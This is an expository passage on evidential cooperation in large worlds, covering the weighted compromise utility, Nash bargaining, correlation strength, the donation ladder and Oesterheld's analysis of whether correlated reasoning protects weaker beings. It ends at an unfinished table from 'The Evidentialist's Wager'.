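The first premise is that the universe is very large. Lukas Gloor summarises the argument in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering. Gloor points out that astronomers can see only part of what exists, because light from beyond a certain distance hasn't had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang. Oesterheld uses the word "multiverse" for any theory on which a great many agents exist, even if they are just very far away in ordinary space.

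The second premise is that some of these agents make decisions in similar ways but have different values. This is possible because agents can use the same decision theory to pursue different goals. Oesterheld imagines a donation game in which sadists are rewarded with hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. If they think alike, each gets more of what he wants by cooperating. The premise matters because agents who also shared the same values would have nothing to trade.

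The argument also assumes that agents care about what happens far away, and that they can sometimes benefit other agents' values while giving up little of their own. In Oesterheld's example, a woman whose only aim is to reduce involuntary suffering lives in a world where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which adds 1 unit to her own values, or she can add 100 units to the values of distant agents who also care about other things, for instance by creating a society whose members live happily, make art and do science. If she considers only what she causes, she should reduce the suffering. But somewhere there may be a man who cares mainly about art, and whose world already has nearly all the art he wants. His world also contains wars, loneliness and suffering animals, and he could relieve much of this while giving up little art. If the two think alike, her choice to help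 other agents' values is evidence that he does the same, which could add much more than 1 unit to her values.

Oesterheld works out an idealized case. Suppose that n agents always decide alike, and that none of their goals helps or hinders another's. Each can add b_own to her own values, or add b_other to the values of k agents picked at random. If she helps others, all n agents do, and each has a k/n chance of picking her. She can expect

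n × (k/n) × b_other = k · b_other,

so she should help others whenever k · b_other is greater than b_own. With one beneficiary each, 100 beats 1, and so would 1.01. An agent in this position has no reason to favour her own values at all, and she needn't help the same agents who help her.

ECL involves no negotiation. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) explains that an agent learns from her own choice that others are more likely to have made the same one. Acausal trade is a different arrangement, in which two agents simulate each other and each helps only if the other does. It is probably feasible only for very advanced AI systems.

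### One compromise for everyone

In real decisions, the options aren't labelled "cooperate" and "defect", and the agents' positions differ. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three correlated players who can send one another cake but can't communicate. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. They would all be better off if the first had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second had one strawberry cake, and the third had two vanilla cakes. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, and no player can easily tell which division her gifts are evidence for.

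Oesterheld proposes that each agent replace her own utility function with a compromise that is the same for everyone:

u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is agent i's utility function and λᵢ is its weight. This form follows from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it must be a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions.

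Oesterheld argued informally that everyone should use the same weights, which the theorem doesn't show. Treutlein (2023) proved it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for agents who can shift smoothly from one goal to another. Different weights leave some gains unused. Suppose one agent could add 1 unit to Alice's values by giving up 2 units for Bob's, while another could add 3 units to Bob's values by giving up 1 for Alice's. If both make the change, Bob's values gain 1 unit and Alice's lose nothing. Such opportunities disappear only when all the agents trade Alice's values against Bob's at the same rate.

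The proof also assumes that value adds up across places, as total happiness does. Each agent can then maximize u\* in her own part of the universe without knowing what the others are doing. This doesn't work for someone who cares about average happiness, or who wants a certain theorem to have at least one proof somewhere. Someone who wants at least one proof would value a new one only if no other civilization already had one.

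Nobody can write u\* down, so Oesterheld suggests rules of thumb. If a resource is worth much more to other widespread values than to an agent's own, she should put it to the use they favour. Where cooperators are evenly split on an issue, neither side should campaign. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly suggested that charities for and against gun control could both give their money to a cause they agree on. Oesterheld's most important recommendation may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, because they would be better at finding out what distant agents want.

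### How to set the weights

An agent who gave her own values extra weight would repeat Dennis's mistake in the donation game, because similar agents would favour their own values too. If two agents each count their own values double, each will keep 10 units rather than give 15 to the other, and both will end up with 10 instead of 15.

Equal weights seem fairer, but their effect depends on the scale of each utility function. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 changes none of her choices, yet it makes her count 100 times as much in the sum. One remedy is to scale every function to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would spend half her resources on the beggar's aims and get little in return. A person who cares above all about some rarely attainable state would also do badly, because almost every achievable outcome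 would score close to 0 for him.

Another remedy is to give every utility function the same variance across the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions this gives all the agents equal voting power, and Oesterheld thought it promising. Treutlein found a case in which it fails. Two players each get 0 if both pursue their own values. The first can give up 1 unit so that the second gains 3. The second can offer nothing in return, because what she would do anyway is already the best she can do for the first. Their utility functions have the same variance, so the compromise requires the first player to make the sacrifice, which leaves her worse off than if she had stayed out.

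Oesterheld's own criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise, or perhaps a gain in proportion to the resources they bring to it. He admits that this is underspecified. An agent's gain could mean the difference between a full compromise and none, or the difference her own participation makes, and these two definitions may lead to different weights.

The weights may also depend on when the agents choose them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and a second has the opposite taste. Tomorrow they will share control of a machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. Each can then send herself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. With equal weights, all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. If the two flavours are equally likely, each agent expects a utility of 2.2, compared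 with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. If the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would like to renegotiate. But both agents do better on average if they keep to the weights they would have chosen before learning the flavour, so Oesterheld recommends updateless choice.

### Who can take part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent's values must meet before other agents can gain by including her in the compromise.

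1. She must care to some extent about the state of the world, and not just about her own acts or feelings. Someone whose only moral concern is to avoid lying herself gains nothing if distant strangers are honest.
2. She must care about parts of the universe where other cooperators live.
3. Others must be able to work out her values in enough detail to act on them.
4. Others must have the power to help. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. People on Earth could do nothing for them, however well the two species' decisions matched.
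5. The compromise must leave her better off. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel, every ton that one of them uses for the other is a ton lost to their own goal.

Oesterheld would also leave out agents who don't cooperate on superrational grounds. Excluding them is evidence only that other cooperators exclude them too, which doesn't harm any cooperator. He warns that a cooperator who excludes anyone else can expect to be excluded in return.

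The third and fifth conditions are the hardest to check. Interests are probably rarely as completely opposed as the queen's and king's, since most resources suit some goals better than others. But an agent can't make use of possible gains unless it knows what the others want and can predict which compromise they will adopt.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein addresses the choice of compromise with the theory of bargaining. Distant agents can't actually bargain, but they might all settle on a solution that stands out because it follows from a few plausible principles. Treutlein's candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a default outcome, which gives each agent i a utility of dᵢ, and selects the achievable outcome x that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

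(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

It leaves nobody worse off than the default, and it selects the same outcome even if an agent's utilities are rescaled. It therefore avoids both the arbitrary scales and the unwelcome sacrifice in the variance example.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, in different places. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each unit that either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so y units spent on them in one place give him √(2y). If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. Bob gains because nobody had been spending on his values where Alice is, so the first units she spends on them are worth more to him than the last units he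 would have spent at home.

Treutlein then drops the assumption that the agents know who the others are. Each has a type, which covers her values and her circumstances. Write p(t′ | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) for what an agent of type t′ contributes to the values of type t. If there are n agents, one of type t expects

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × [the sum over all types t′ of p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)].

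The first term is what she contributes to her own values, and the rest is what everyone else contributes to them. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, so her choice matters to her mainly as evidence of what others do, including those who share her values and would give up something by compromising.

The gains shrink quickly as she becomes less confident that there are agents with other values to trade with. Take two types with equal resources, whose values both have square-root returns. The Nash solution gives:

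| Probability that another agent has the other values | Share of resources each agent spends on the other values | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Researchers call this a double decrease because each agent expects fewer others to help her and also gives less herself. If returns are logarithmic, the first units spent on a neglected goal are worth even more, and the gains shrink more slowly.

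Treutlein also shows that such a compromise can be stable among evidential reasoners. In what the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn called a dependency equilibrium, the agents share beliefs about how their acts are correlated, and none expects a better outcome from any other act than from the one she performs. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium. So is any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium, so a great many compromises qualify. Agents could therefore consistently believe in the Nash solution, but the result gives them no reason to expect that solution rather than another.

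Two further problems remain open. First, the solution depends on the default, and Treutlein isn't sure what the default should be when there is no real negotiation that could break down. Everyone might pursue her own values, or everyone might act to strengthen her bargaining position. Second, groups may break away if they can do better by cooperating only among themselves. When two agents cooperate, the side effects can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If outsiders respond to a breakaway group by pursuing their own values, sometimes no compromise exists that every group would want to stay in.

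### Agents in unequal positions

Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, uses the word "action" broadly, to include thinking a certain thought or deciding by a certain method, so that two agents with quite different options can still make the same choice. A human and an alien may have no physical act in common, but both can decide to be more inclined to help other agents' values. Nguyen and Aldred similarly hope that many agents will find it natural to commit themselves to the combined values of everyone who does ECL. They also mention unpublished work arguing that the agents' options differ too much for ECL to matter in practice.

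Finnveden goes on to derive a formula for when two groups can make a deal that benefits both. A simple version of the problem shows what such a deal depends on. Suppose that for each unit members of group A give up, they can add r_A units to B's values, and that members of B can add r_B units to A's values for each unit they give up. Let s_A be the evidential gap between a member of A and the members of B, divided by the gap between her and the other members of A. Define s_B in the same way for B. When a member of A cooperates, she gets evidence that her own group is giving up resources and that the other group is helping. If both groups are large and can adjust how much they give, some deal benefits both when

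r_A × r_B × s_A × s_B > 1.

The number of agents in each group doesn't affect whether both groups can gain, because a smaller group can make up for its size by giving more per member, as long as it has enough to give. If each group can give up 1 unit of value to create 100 for the other, as in Oesterheld's example, both can gain even if each is only a little more than 1% as correlated with the other group as with its own. If giving up 1 unit creates only 1.2, each must be more than about 83% as correlated with the other group as with its own.

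### Weak and negative correlations

Oesterheld accepts that most distant agents have probably never thought about superrationality. He supposes that 99.99% of them aren't correlated with us at all on this question. If the remaining 0.01% include a billion agents, and one person's cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

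That average is consistent with two situations. If the billion agents' responses are largely independent of one another, she can be almost certain that millions more will cooperate if she does. But there might instead be a 1% chance that all of them follow her and a 99% chance that none do. Nguyen and Aldred think the second situation is unlikely for anyone who isn't already very confident in CDT.

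Some correlations might also be negative, so that cooperating would be a sign that others defect. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general rule. Suppose someone thinks that 0.1% of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate. If she then learns that one of them, chosen at random, cooperates, she would normally raise her estimate.

There is also a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same, so three agents can't all be opposites. To extend this to n agents, score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, and the variance of a single decision is at most 1/4. It follows that the average covariance between two different agents' decisions is at least

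−1 / (4(n − 1)),

while it can be as high as +1/4. If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation can therefore indicate at most one fewer cooperator among all the others, but it can indicate up to n − 1 more. The limit applies only to the average, so an unusual agent could still have many negative correlations. It also doesn't show that the average is noticeably above zero.

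### Correlation only with near copies

The figure of ten million includes only the benefits of cooperating. If those who share an agent's values also decide as she does, her cooperation is evidence that they are diverting resources from those values too. Doubling every correlation would double both the benefits and the costs. So even in a large population, ECL is justified only if her correlation with agents who have other values is strong enough compared with her correlation with agents who share hers.

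Oesterheld considers the possibility that a person's decisions are correlated only with those of very close copies, who would mostly want the same things. He doubts this because agents with very different minds and goals can use the same decision theory. Gloor adds that people in the effective altruism movement who share values sometimes disagree strongly about decision theory, and vice versa.

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), replies that a shared decision theory isn't enough to make two agents' decisions match. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it. If her own decisions can differ from one day to the next, an alien's are much less likely to match them. Buhler compares this to evolution, in which two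 animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a recent common ancestor. An agent similar enough to match someone's decisions would probably have a similar history, and therefore similar values. Buhler later posted the piece with a warning that it may not reflect his current views, and he considers it superseded by DiGiovanni's work.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, which dates from 2023, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this makes ECL a poor guide for humans and early AI systems, and probably for superintelligent ones too.

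Buhler describes ECL as a separate prisoner's dilemma with every other agent. In *Appendix*, a companion to one of his earlier posts, he calculates that with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent should cooperate only if the chance that her decision is linked to the other's is more than 1/3. No human could reasonably be that confident about an alien. But this threshold is too high for ECL, because a single sacrifice is evidence about what all the other agents do, as in the donation game with twenty players.

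The condition for two groups is a better test. Buhler and DiGiovanni may well be right that people are more correlated with those who share their values. If the correlation is ten times as strong, cooperating with the other side makes sense only when agents can give up 1 unit to produce more than 10 for that side. Oesterheld assumed such opportunities in his example. The disagreement is about how common they really are. That depends on how quickly returns diminish and how well agents understand one another's values, and nobody has measured either.

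### Whether anyone can know distant values

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part could ruin the result. For example, a being that understood everything about human values except boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, a well-meant attempt to serve them might produce something no alien wants.

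Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger. A world of repetitive happiness would still be much better than one full of suffering. An agent also doesn't have to benefit a particular species. A slightly wrong guess about values will usually suit someone else if the values of evolved beings vary continuously, but it will help nobody if they form small clusters with nothing in between. Oesterheld suggests that the gaps between religions on Earth are partly accidents of history, and that a large enough universe would fill many of them. He also expects theories of biological and cultural evolution to provide some evidence about what other civilizations value.

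Gloor proposes a more modest version of ECL. Other parts of the universe probably resemble this one in some ways, so people could treat the values found on Earth as a sample and cooperate with those. They could also pursue aims that nearly every value system supports. This version would be much easier to follow, but much of what it recommended would be ordinary cooperation, which people already have other reasons to practise.

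Buhler objects that even perfect knowledge of what superrational agents value on average wouldn't be enough. A person benefits only from agents whose decisions match hers, and those agents may not be representative of superrational agents. If her decisions match only those of agents who came to resemble her through some very specific process, their values may be unusual in ways that she can't predict. She would then be more likely to waste her resources than to gain from a trade. Also, if she is bad at working out what distant agents want, the agents who reason as she does are probably bad at working out what she wants.

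These doubts make it hard to say what anyone should do differently because of ECL, but they don't show that it is wrong in principle, and Buhler accepts that in theory people should engage in it. Some of the research took place at CLR and its predecessor, but CLR's *Overview* says ECL isn't currently one of its research priorities.

### Infinite populations

The theories of physics that make the universe large enough for ECL often make it infinite, and the sums in the argument may then be undefined. Nguyen and Aldred give the example of an agent with infinitely many copies. If she gains a dollar, so do all her copies, and infinitely many dollars go towards her values. If she gains two dollars, the total is the same infinity, so on this way of counting, defecting for $1 is as good as cooperating for $10.

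Gloor answers that infinity is a problem for any theory that adds up value across the universe, so counting it against ECL alone would be inconsistent. Nguyen and Aldred agree. They mention several proposed solutions, including measuring value within an expanding region of space, discounting some locations in a principled way, and using an extended number system in which some infinities are larger than others. Each would rank the two-dollar outcome as better, but they don't think any account of infinite value is fully satisfactory.

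The problem is probably worse for ECL than these replies suggest. A causal decision theorist can ignore everything her act leaves unchanged, so if she can affect only finitely many people, the difference between her options is finite even if the universe is infinite. An evidential decision theorist with infinitely many correlated counterparts can't ignore them, because her choice is evidence about what they all do. The difference between her options may therefore be infinite, and she has to rely on one of the proposed solutions.

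Treutlein avoids the issue by assuming finitely many agents, and thinks it plausible that a solution to the general problem would leave the model's conclusions intact. Treutlein is more worried that agents and their values may vary continuously rather than fall into finitely many types. Dividing the continuum into types might give roughly the same results, but the general case could also raise new problems.

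## Whether correlation gives the strong a reason to help the weak, from 2017

An agent who takes part in ECL may help beings who will never do anything for her, because the benefits she hopes for come from other agents elsewhere. The same reasoning might apply to beings too weak to repay anyone. If so, a powerful agent has a selfish reason to treat the powerless well even when she could get away with mistreating them. Oesterheld explored this possibility in 2017, using an idea from Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006).

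### Help without repayment

Ordinary reciprocity works through consequences. A farmer helps his neighbour bring in the harvest because the neighbour might otherwise refuse to help him next year. This works only if the two will meet again, each has something to offer, and each can see what the other did.

In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that when agents are correlated, one person's decision to help a second may mirror a third person's decision to help the first. Suppose Ann can help Beth, and Beth can help Carl. If Ann and Beth think alike, Beth's decision to help Carl is evidence that Ann helps Beth. This holds even if Carl has nothing to give and Ann never finds out what Beth did. Beth also gains nothing by only pretending to help, since that would be evidence that Ann is pretending too.

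Drescher thinks Beth should help Carl even if she already knows Ann has helped her, just as he would leave the thousand dollars in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would disagree, because Beth's choice is no longer evidence about Ann's, so this part of his view requires updateless choice. He also said that his argument assumed perfectly rational players who know one another to be rational, and that he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of people who fall short of this. EDT partly addresses this problem, since Beth can estimate the evidential gap between her choice and Ann's and help Carl if it is large enough.

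Oesterheld illustrates the difference from ordinary reciprocity with six players in a ring. Each can give the next player $5 or keep $2. If they play many times and can see what the player before them did, they can sustain cooperation by copying that player's last move. But a player's generosity must then pass through all five others before it comes back to her, and any one of them can stop it by not passing it on. If the players' decisions are correlated, each only has to consider how closely she resembles the player before her, so the size of the ring makes no difference.

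### The donation ladder

Oesterheld then turns the ring into a long list, which he calls a donation ladder. Each player can again give the next player $5 or keep $2, but nobody can give to the first player, and the last has nobody to give to. The players don't know their positions. Repeating the game wouldn't give them a causal reason to cooperate, because nothing a player does can affect anyone above her.

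An EDT agent can still have a reason to give. Let q be the probability that she has a predecessor, and take the evidential gap between her choice and that predecessor's. Giving costs her $2, and she should do it when

5 × q × gap > 2.

In a long list q is close to 1, so the gap must exceed 0.4. That corresponds to a predecessor who makes the same choice as she does 70% of the time. In a short list the gap has to be larger:

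| Players on the list | Chance of having a predecessor | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.40 |

If the chance of having a predecessor is below 40%, she should keep the money even if all the players are perfect copies.

When everyone gives, the first player gets nothing and the others get $5 each. When everyone keeps the money, each player gets $2. Everyone except the first player is therefore better off if all of them give.

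In another of Oesterheld's games, each player can either keep $5 or give $2 each to at least three players further down the list. If each gives to exactly three, a typical player has about three players above her who could give to her, so cooperation pays when 3 × 2 × gap exceeds 5. The gap must be more than 0.83 because giving up $5 produces only $6 for others.

### What players lose by knowing their positions

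Now suppose the players learn their positions before they choose. Player 1 has no predecessor, so she keeps her $2. Player 2 can work this out, so his choice is no longer evidence about hers, and he keeps his money too. Player 3 can predict what player 2 will do, and so on down to player 42, who defects because he expects the 41 players above him to defect. Oesterheld compares this to the standard argument for defecting throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players know which round is the last.

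He suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think about the chain at all. Player 42 could assume that player 41, whose situation is almost the same, will make the same choice. This advice is hard to follow for anyone who already understands the problem, and player 1 will almost certainly notice that nobody is above her.

Rough knowledge of one's position does less harm. Suppose the gap is 0.7 and the players learn only which group of ten they are in. A player in the first ten has a 90% chance of having a predecessor, who is in the same group and knows no more than she does. Giving is worth 5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = $3.15 to her, so she gives, and the chain of defection never starts. With groups of two, giving is worth only 5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $1.75 to players in the first pair, so they keep their money. A player in the second pair then has a 50% chance that her predecessor belongs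 to the first pair and will give her nothing. Giving is therefore also worth $1.75 to her, so she keeps her money too, and the same reasoning applies to each later pair.

Updateless players avoid the problem. Before learning their positions, players on a list of 100 can expect an average of $4.95 if they all always give, and $2 if they all always keep the money. They wouldn't want to make an exception even for player 1, because letting her keep her money would gain her $2 but cost player 2 $5. An updateless player 1 therefore gives up $2 although she knows she will get nothing.

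Oesterheld concedes that a player 1 who isn't already updateless gains by defecting once she knows her position. The average of $4.95 matters to her only if she should take into account the positions she might have occupied. A player who has always known that she is first may see no reason to do so.

### A civilization that meets a weaker one

Oesterheld's main example of such a hierarchy is a universe containing many civilizations with similar evolutionary histories but at very different stages of development. Most of them hide, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. The leader of one civilization comes across another that hasn't yet harnessed the energy of its star and still suffers from diseases that her technology could cure instantly. Her advisers point out that its defences are very weak, and recommend destroying it and taking its resources.

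Oesterheld thinks she should reject this advice if the civilizations' decisions are correlated strongly enough. Her choice is then evidence of what a stronger civilization would do on discovering hers. If conquest would gain her g, and being conquered would cost her h, she should spare the weaker civilization when

(chance of meeting a stronger one) × gap × h > g.

The gap here is between her decision and that of the stronger civilization. How the weaker one reasons doesn't yet come into it.

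Meeting a weaker civilization should lower her estimate of the first factor. If she begins with no idea where hers ranks, the chance that another is stronger is 1/2, but after she has met a weaker one, the chance that the next is stronger falls to 1/3. (There are three ways to rank three civilizations so that the first is above the second, and the third is strongest in only one of them.) After ten weaker ones, the chance is 1/12. With a gap of 0.2, she should spare the first civilization if being conquered would be more than 15 times as bad for her as conquest would be good. For the tenth, it has to be more than 60 times as bad. The argument for sparing therefore weakens with each weaker civilization she meets, though a leader who values survival far above a few extra planets might still spare the tenth.

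Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might even hide to keep one another from learning how they rank in power. If they all displayed their power, the strongest would know it was the strongest and would have no reason to be kind, unless it was updateless or had already committed itself to kindness.

A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, a forum post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, turns this into a general objection. An agent that knew it was the most powerful would probably have no interest in this kind of cooperation. The commenter doubts that any agent could be certain of its rank, but expects agents to be less interested in cooperating the more powerful they are. Uncertainty about rank should reduce this effect, and so should codes of honour that lead agents to punish defectors even when doing so harms the punisher. The commenter sees no reason why these two factors would exactly cancel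 the effect, and concludes that the moral norms of powerful beings should count for more in any compromise. If so, the argument protects the weak less than it is supposed to.

Critch's post argues, more hopefully, that civilizations that reflect on which norms others could accept would probably agree to respect boundaries, for example by getting consent before visiting another civilization's planet. But Critch strongly suspects that such norms aren't compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

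In another forum post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares criticizes the related suggestion that an AI system that wanted only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. He replies that this misunderstands theories such as FDT, which don't make agents friendly to one another. The ladder supports his reply. The system would have a reason to spare humans only if it believed that a stronger agent might take what it has, and that its treatment of humans is connected with how that agent will treat it, and it could reasonably doubt both.

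Other forum writers defend kindness to the weak by appealing to reputation. If each civilization treats the next weaker one as well as the weaker one treated those below it, then every civilization except the strongest has an ordinary causal reason to behave well. But this works only if the strong can find out how the weak have behaved. Universal selfishness is also stable, because a civilization that expects no mercy from stronger ones gains nothing by showing any.

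### Who falls outside the arrangement

In the story of Ann, Beth and Carl, Beth's evidence about Ann didn't depend on what Carl was like. It would be the same if Carl were a hen. The argument may therefore seem to protect every weak being that a stronger one could help.

Oesterheld draws the opposite conclusion, because his compromise leaves out everyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally. If Beth helps only those who do, Ann will probably do the same. Beth then still qualifies for Ann's help, and she keeps the resources she would have used to help everyone else.

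A being qualifies for help because of how it makes decisions, and it needn't help in return. Oesterheld imagines universes with laws so simple that their inhabitants have no reason to believe in other universes. They cooperate superrationally, but only among themselves. He thinks the inhabitants of more complicated universes should still help them, because there may also be agents elsewhere whom the helpers know nothing about.

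Many beings fail this test. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, a strict causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. Superrationality gives nobody a reason to help her, however much she can suffer. The same is true of many philosophers who work on decision theory. It is also true of young children and non-human animals, most or all of whom don't reason superrationally. Oesterheld says that he cares about all of them for their own sake, and concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality differ on who matters.

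According to a reader's summary on a forum, Drescher set a broader boundary, which includes any being that compares its options and chooses one to achieve a goal. Many animals would presumably qualify. A hen that chooses between two patches of ground has goals that Beth could help it achieve. But it doesn't follow that Beth should help. If Ann's rule covers Beth but not hens, Beth loses nothing by adopting the same rule.

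Infants have a somewhat better claim, because most of them will grow up to be reasoners. Drescher and Oesterheld both note that a person can help her future selves but they can never repay her. Generations are similar, since adults look after infants who will later decide whether to look after infants of their own. But an adult already knows that somebody looked after her, so her choice gives her no evidence about it, and she has this reason to help only if she chooses updatelessly. The reason also covers only children who can be expected to grow up, so it doesn't explain why it is wrong to hurt a dying child.

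### From our treatment of animals to our treatment by stronger agents

Some forum writers have tried to extend the argument to animals. They say that if a person thinks it best to kill weaker beings whenever this is convenient, a stronger being in a similar position would think it best to kill her. Her treatment of hens is therefore evidence of how stronger agents treat humans.

The argument depends on what makes the two positions similar. A woman who stops eating hens can be described as sparing animals, beings that can suffer, or beings that can't defend themselves. Her choice is evidence about what a stronger agent will do only if the same description also fits that agent's choice. A machine that has never encountered an animal won't share a policy of sparing animals. Critics on the same forums ask why a powerful AI system would group humans with other animals rather than, for example,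 with beings that can do mathematics.

"Sparing beings that can suffer" is a better candidate, since an agent of any kind could adopt that policy. But as Dennis found in the donation game, the agents must also share a reason for their actions. If the woman spares hens because she sympathizes with them, her choice is evidence about agents who feel a similar sympathy. They might well spare humans, but a selfish person can't obtain this evidence by acting as though she felt sympathy. If instead she spares hens to get evidence that stronger agents will spare her, her choice is evidence about agents who reason strategically, as she does. Those agents can see, as she can, that a rule of sparing only reasoners would protect them just as well from anyone stronger and would require them to give up less.

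She might answer that she can't be sure she counts as a reasoner. The line between reasoners and everyone else seems natural to humans partly because it places them among the reasoners. An agent that understood decision theory far better might regard human attempts at it much as people regard a hen's choices.

Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a draft about applying ECL in practice, describes a mistake he calls superrationalizing, in which the rule someone thinks she is following isn't the one that guides her. Gloor's example is a group whose values are easy to serve. Its members reason crudely about cooperation only because they would benefit if everyone did, and they expect others to reason the same way. But groups with more complicated values don't share that motive. Similarly, a person may believe that she excludes hens because they can't reason about cooperation, when she really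 excludes them because including them would require large sacrifices. A stronger agent with the same motive would exclude her.

A rough calculation shows what the reply needs. Suppose that extending her rule to animals would cost the woman 1 unit of value, and that being spared by a stronger agent would be worth 100. She thinks there is a 50% chance that such an agent will decide her fate, and a 20% chance that it would count her as a non-reasoner. If the evidential gap between her decision about non-reasoners and the agent's is 0.1, including animals is worth

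100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1,

and she just breaks even.

The last two numbers are unlikely to both be high. An agent that considers human reasoning too crude to count probably reasons very differently from humans, so her decision is poor evidence about what it will decide. If it reasons much as she does, she probably qualifies already and has no need to protect hens. The argument works only for agents that are similar enough to her that her choice is evidence about theirs, but that would still exclude her. Such agents may exist, but there is no particular reason to expect many.

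The extension is more plausible when the stronger and weaker parties are making the same kind of decision. Oesterheld quotes a proposal by Paul Almond about civilizations that can simulate others. Such a civilization might itself be inside a simulation, at the mercy of whoever runs it. If it runs many simulations and treats the inhabitants kindly, this is evidence that other civilizations do too, possibly including the one simulating it. Both parties are deciding how to treat the people they simulate, so it is easier to find a description that fits both decisions. But the inhabitants in Almond's proposal are reasoners like their creators. If a simulation also contained hens, there would still be a question of whether correlation gives the creators a reason to treat the hens kindly.

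### Luca and the beings he thinks feel nothing

In another of Oesterheld's examples, correlation gives an agent a reason to help beings that he thinks have no welfare. Luca believes that ordinary computation can't produce consciousness, and he cares mainly about conscious experiences. He also believes that many parallel universes exist, including some that are entirely computable. He thinks the inhabitants of the computable ones feel nothing, so he doesn't care what happens to them.

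Luca nevertheless concludes that these beings can reason about Newcomb's problem much as humans do, since working out conditional probabilities doesn't require feelings. Using a supercomputer in his basement, he predicts what some of them value and finds ways to promote those values in our universe while sacrificing very little of his own. They care about universes like his but can't do anything for him in their own.

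Oesterheld thinks Luca has good reason to help. If he helps, it becomes more likely that other agents, including some he could never benefit, will promote Luca's goals elsewhere. He doesn't have to change his mind about consciousness, because he would be serving the beings' goals, and a being can have goals that someone else could advance even if nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it.

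A hen is in the reverse position, because things can probably go well or badly for her, but she doesn't reason in a way that would qualify her for the arrangement. An agent who relied on correlation alone would therefore work for Luca's unfeeling strangers and ignore the hen. Having moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, is different from making decisions that are correlated with someone else's.

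Oesterheld rejects Drescher's hope that reasoning of this kind could provide a basis for ethics and derive what people ought to do from facts about the world. He compares a superrational cooperator to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because she would suffer if she didn't. The cooperator has found a new way to pursue her existing goals without learning whether they are good. If she cares only about herself, correlation may lead her to help many others, but for her own benefit.

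Animals may still benefit indirectly, because some of the agents who do qualify care about them. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding and artistic beings, ugly to human eyes, who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures each year. He suspects that many of the people who cared about such remote and ugly aliens at all would also care about their victims, and would think much less of the civilization for harming them. Many distant cooperators may judge humanity the same way for how it treats animals. Someone who doesn't care about hens could then have a reason to treat them better, as part of a compromise with agents who do.

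On this account, a hen is much like a painting that an art lover wants to preserve. Her protection depends on how many cooperators value her welfare, how strongly they value it, and how closely their decisions correlate with those of the people who keep hens. If most cooperators cared more about cheap eggs than about her welfare, the compromise would favour cheap eggs.

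## Stakes and risk when many agents decide alike, from 2019

Correlation can change what an altruist should do, even though she wants to help others whether or not anyone decides as she does. If her choice is evidence that thousands of similar agents will do good in the same way, it has far higher stakes under EDT than under CDT. One argument based on this difference is that she should usually follow EDT even if she thinks it is probably wrong. Another is that an altruist who follows EDT has to give up any special caution about risk.

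### A bet on evidential decision theory

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, presents the first argument. It appeared as a working paper in 2019 and in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. The paper replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease, one in the first box (A) and either ten or none in the second (B).

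| | Ten doses in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
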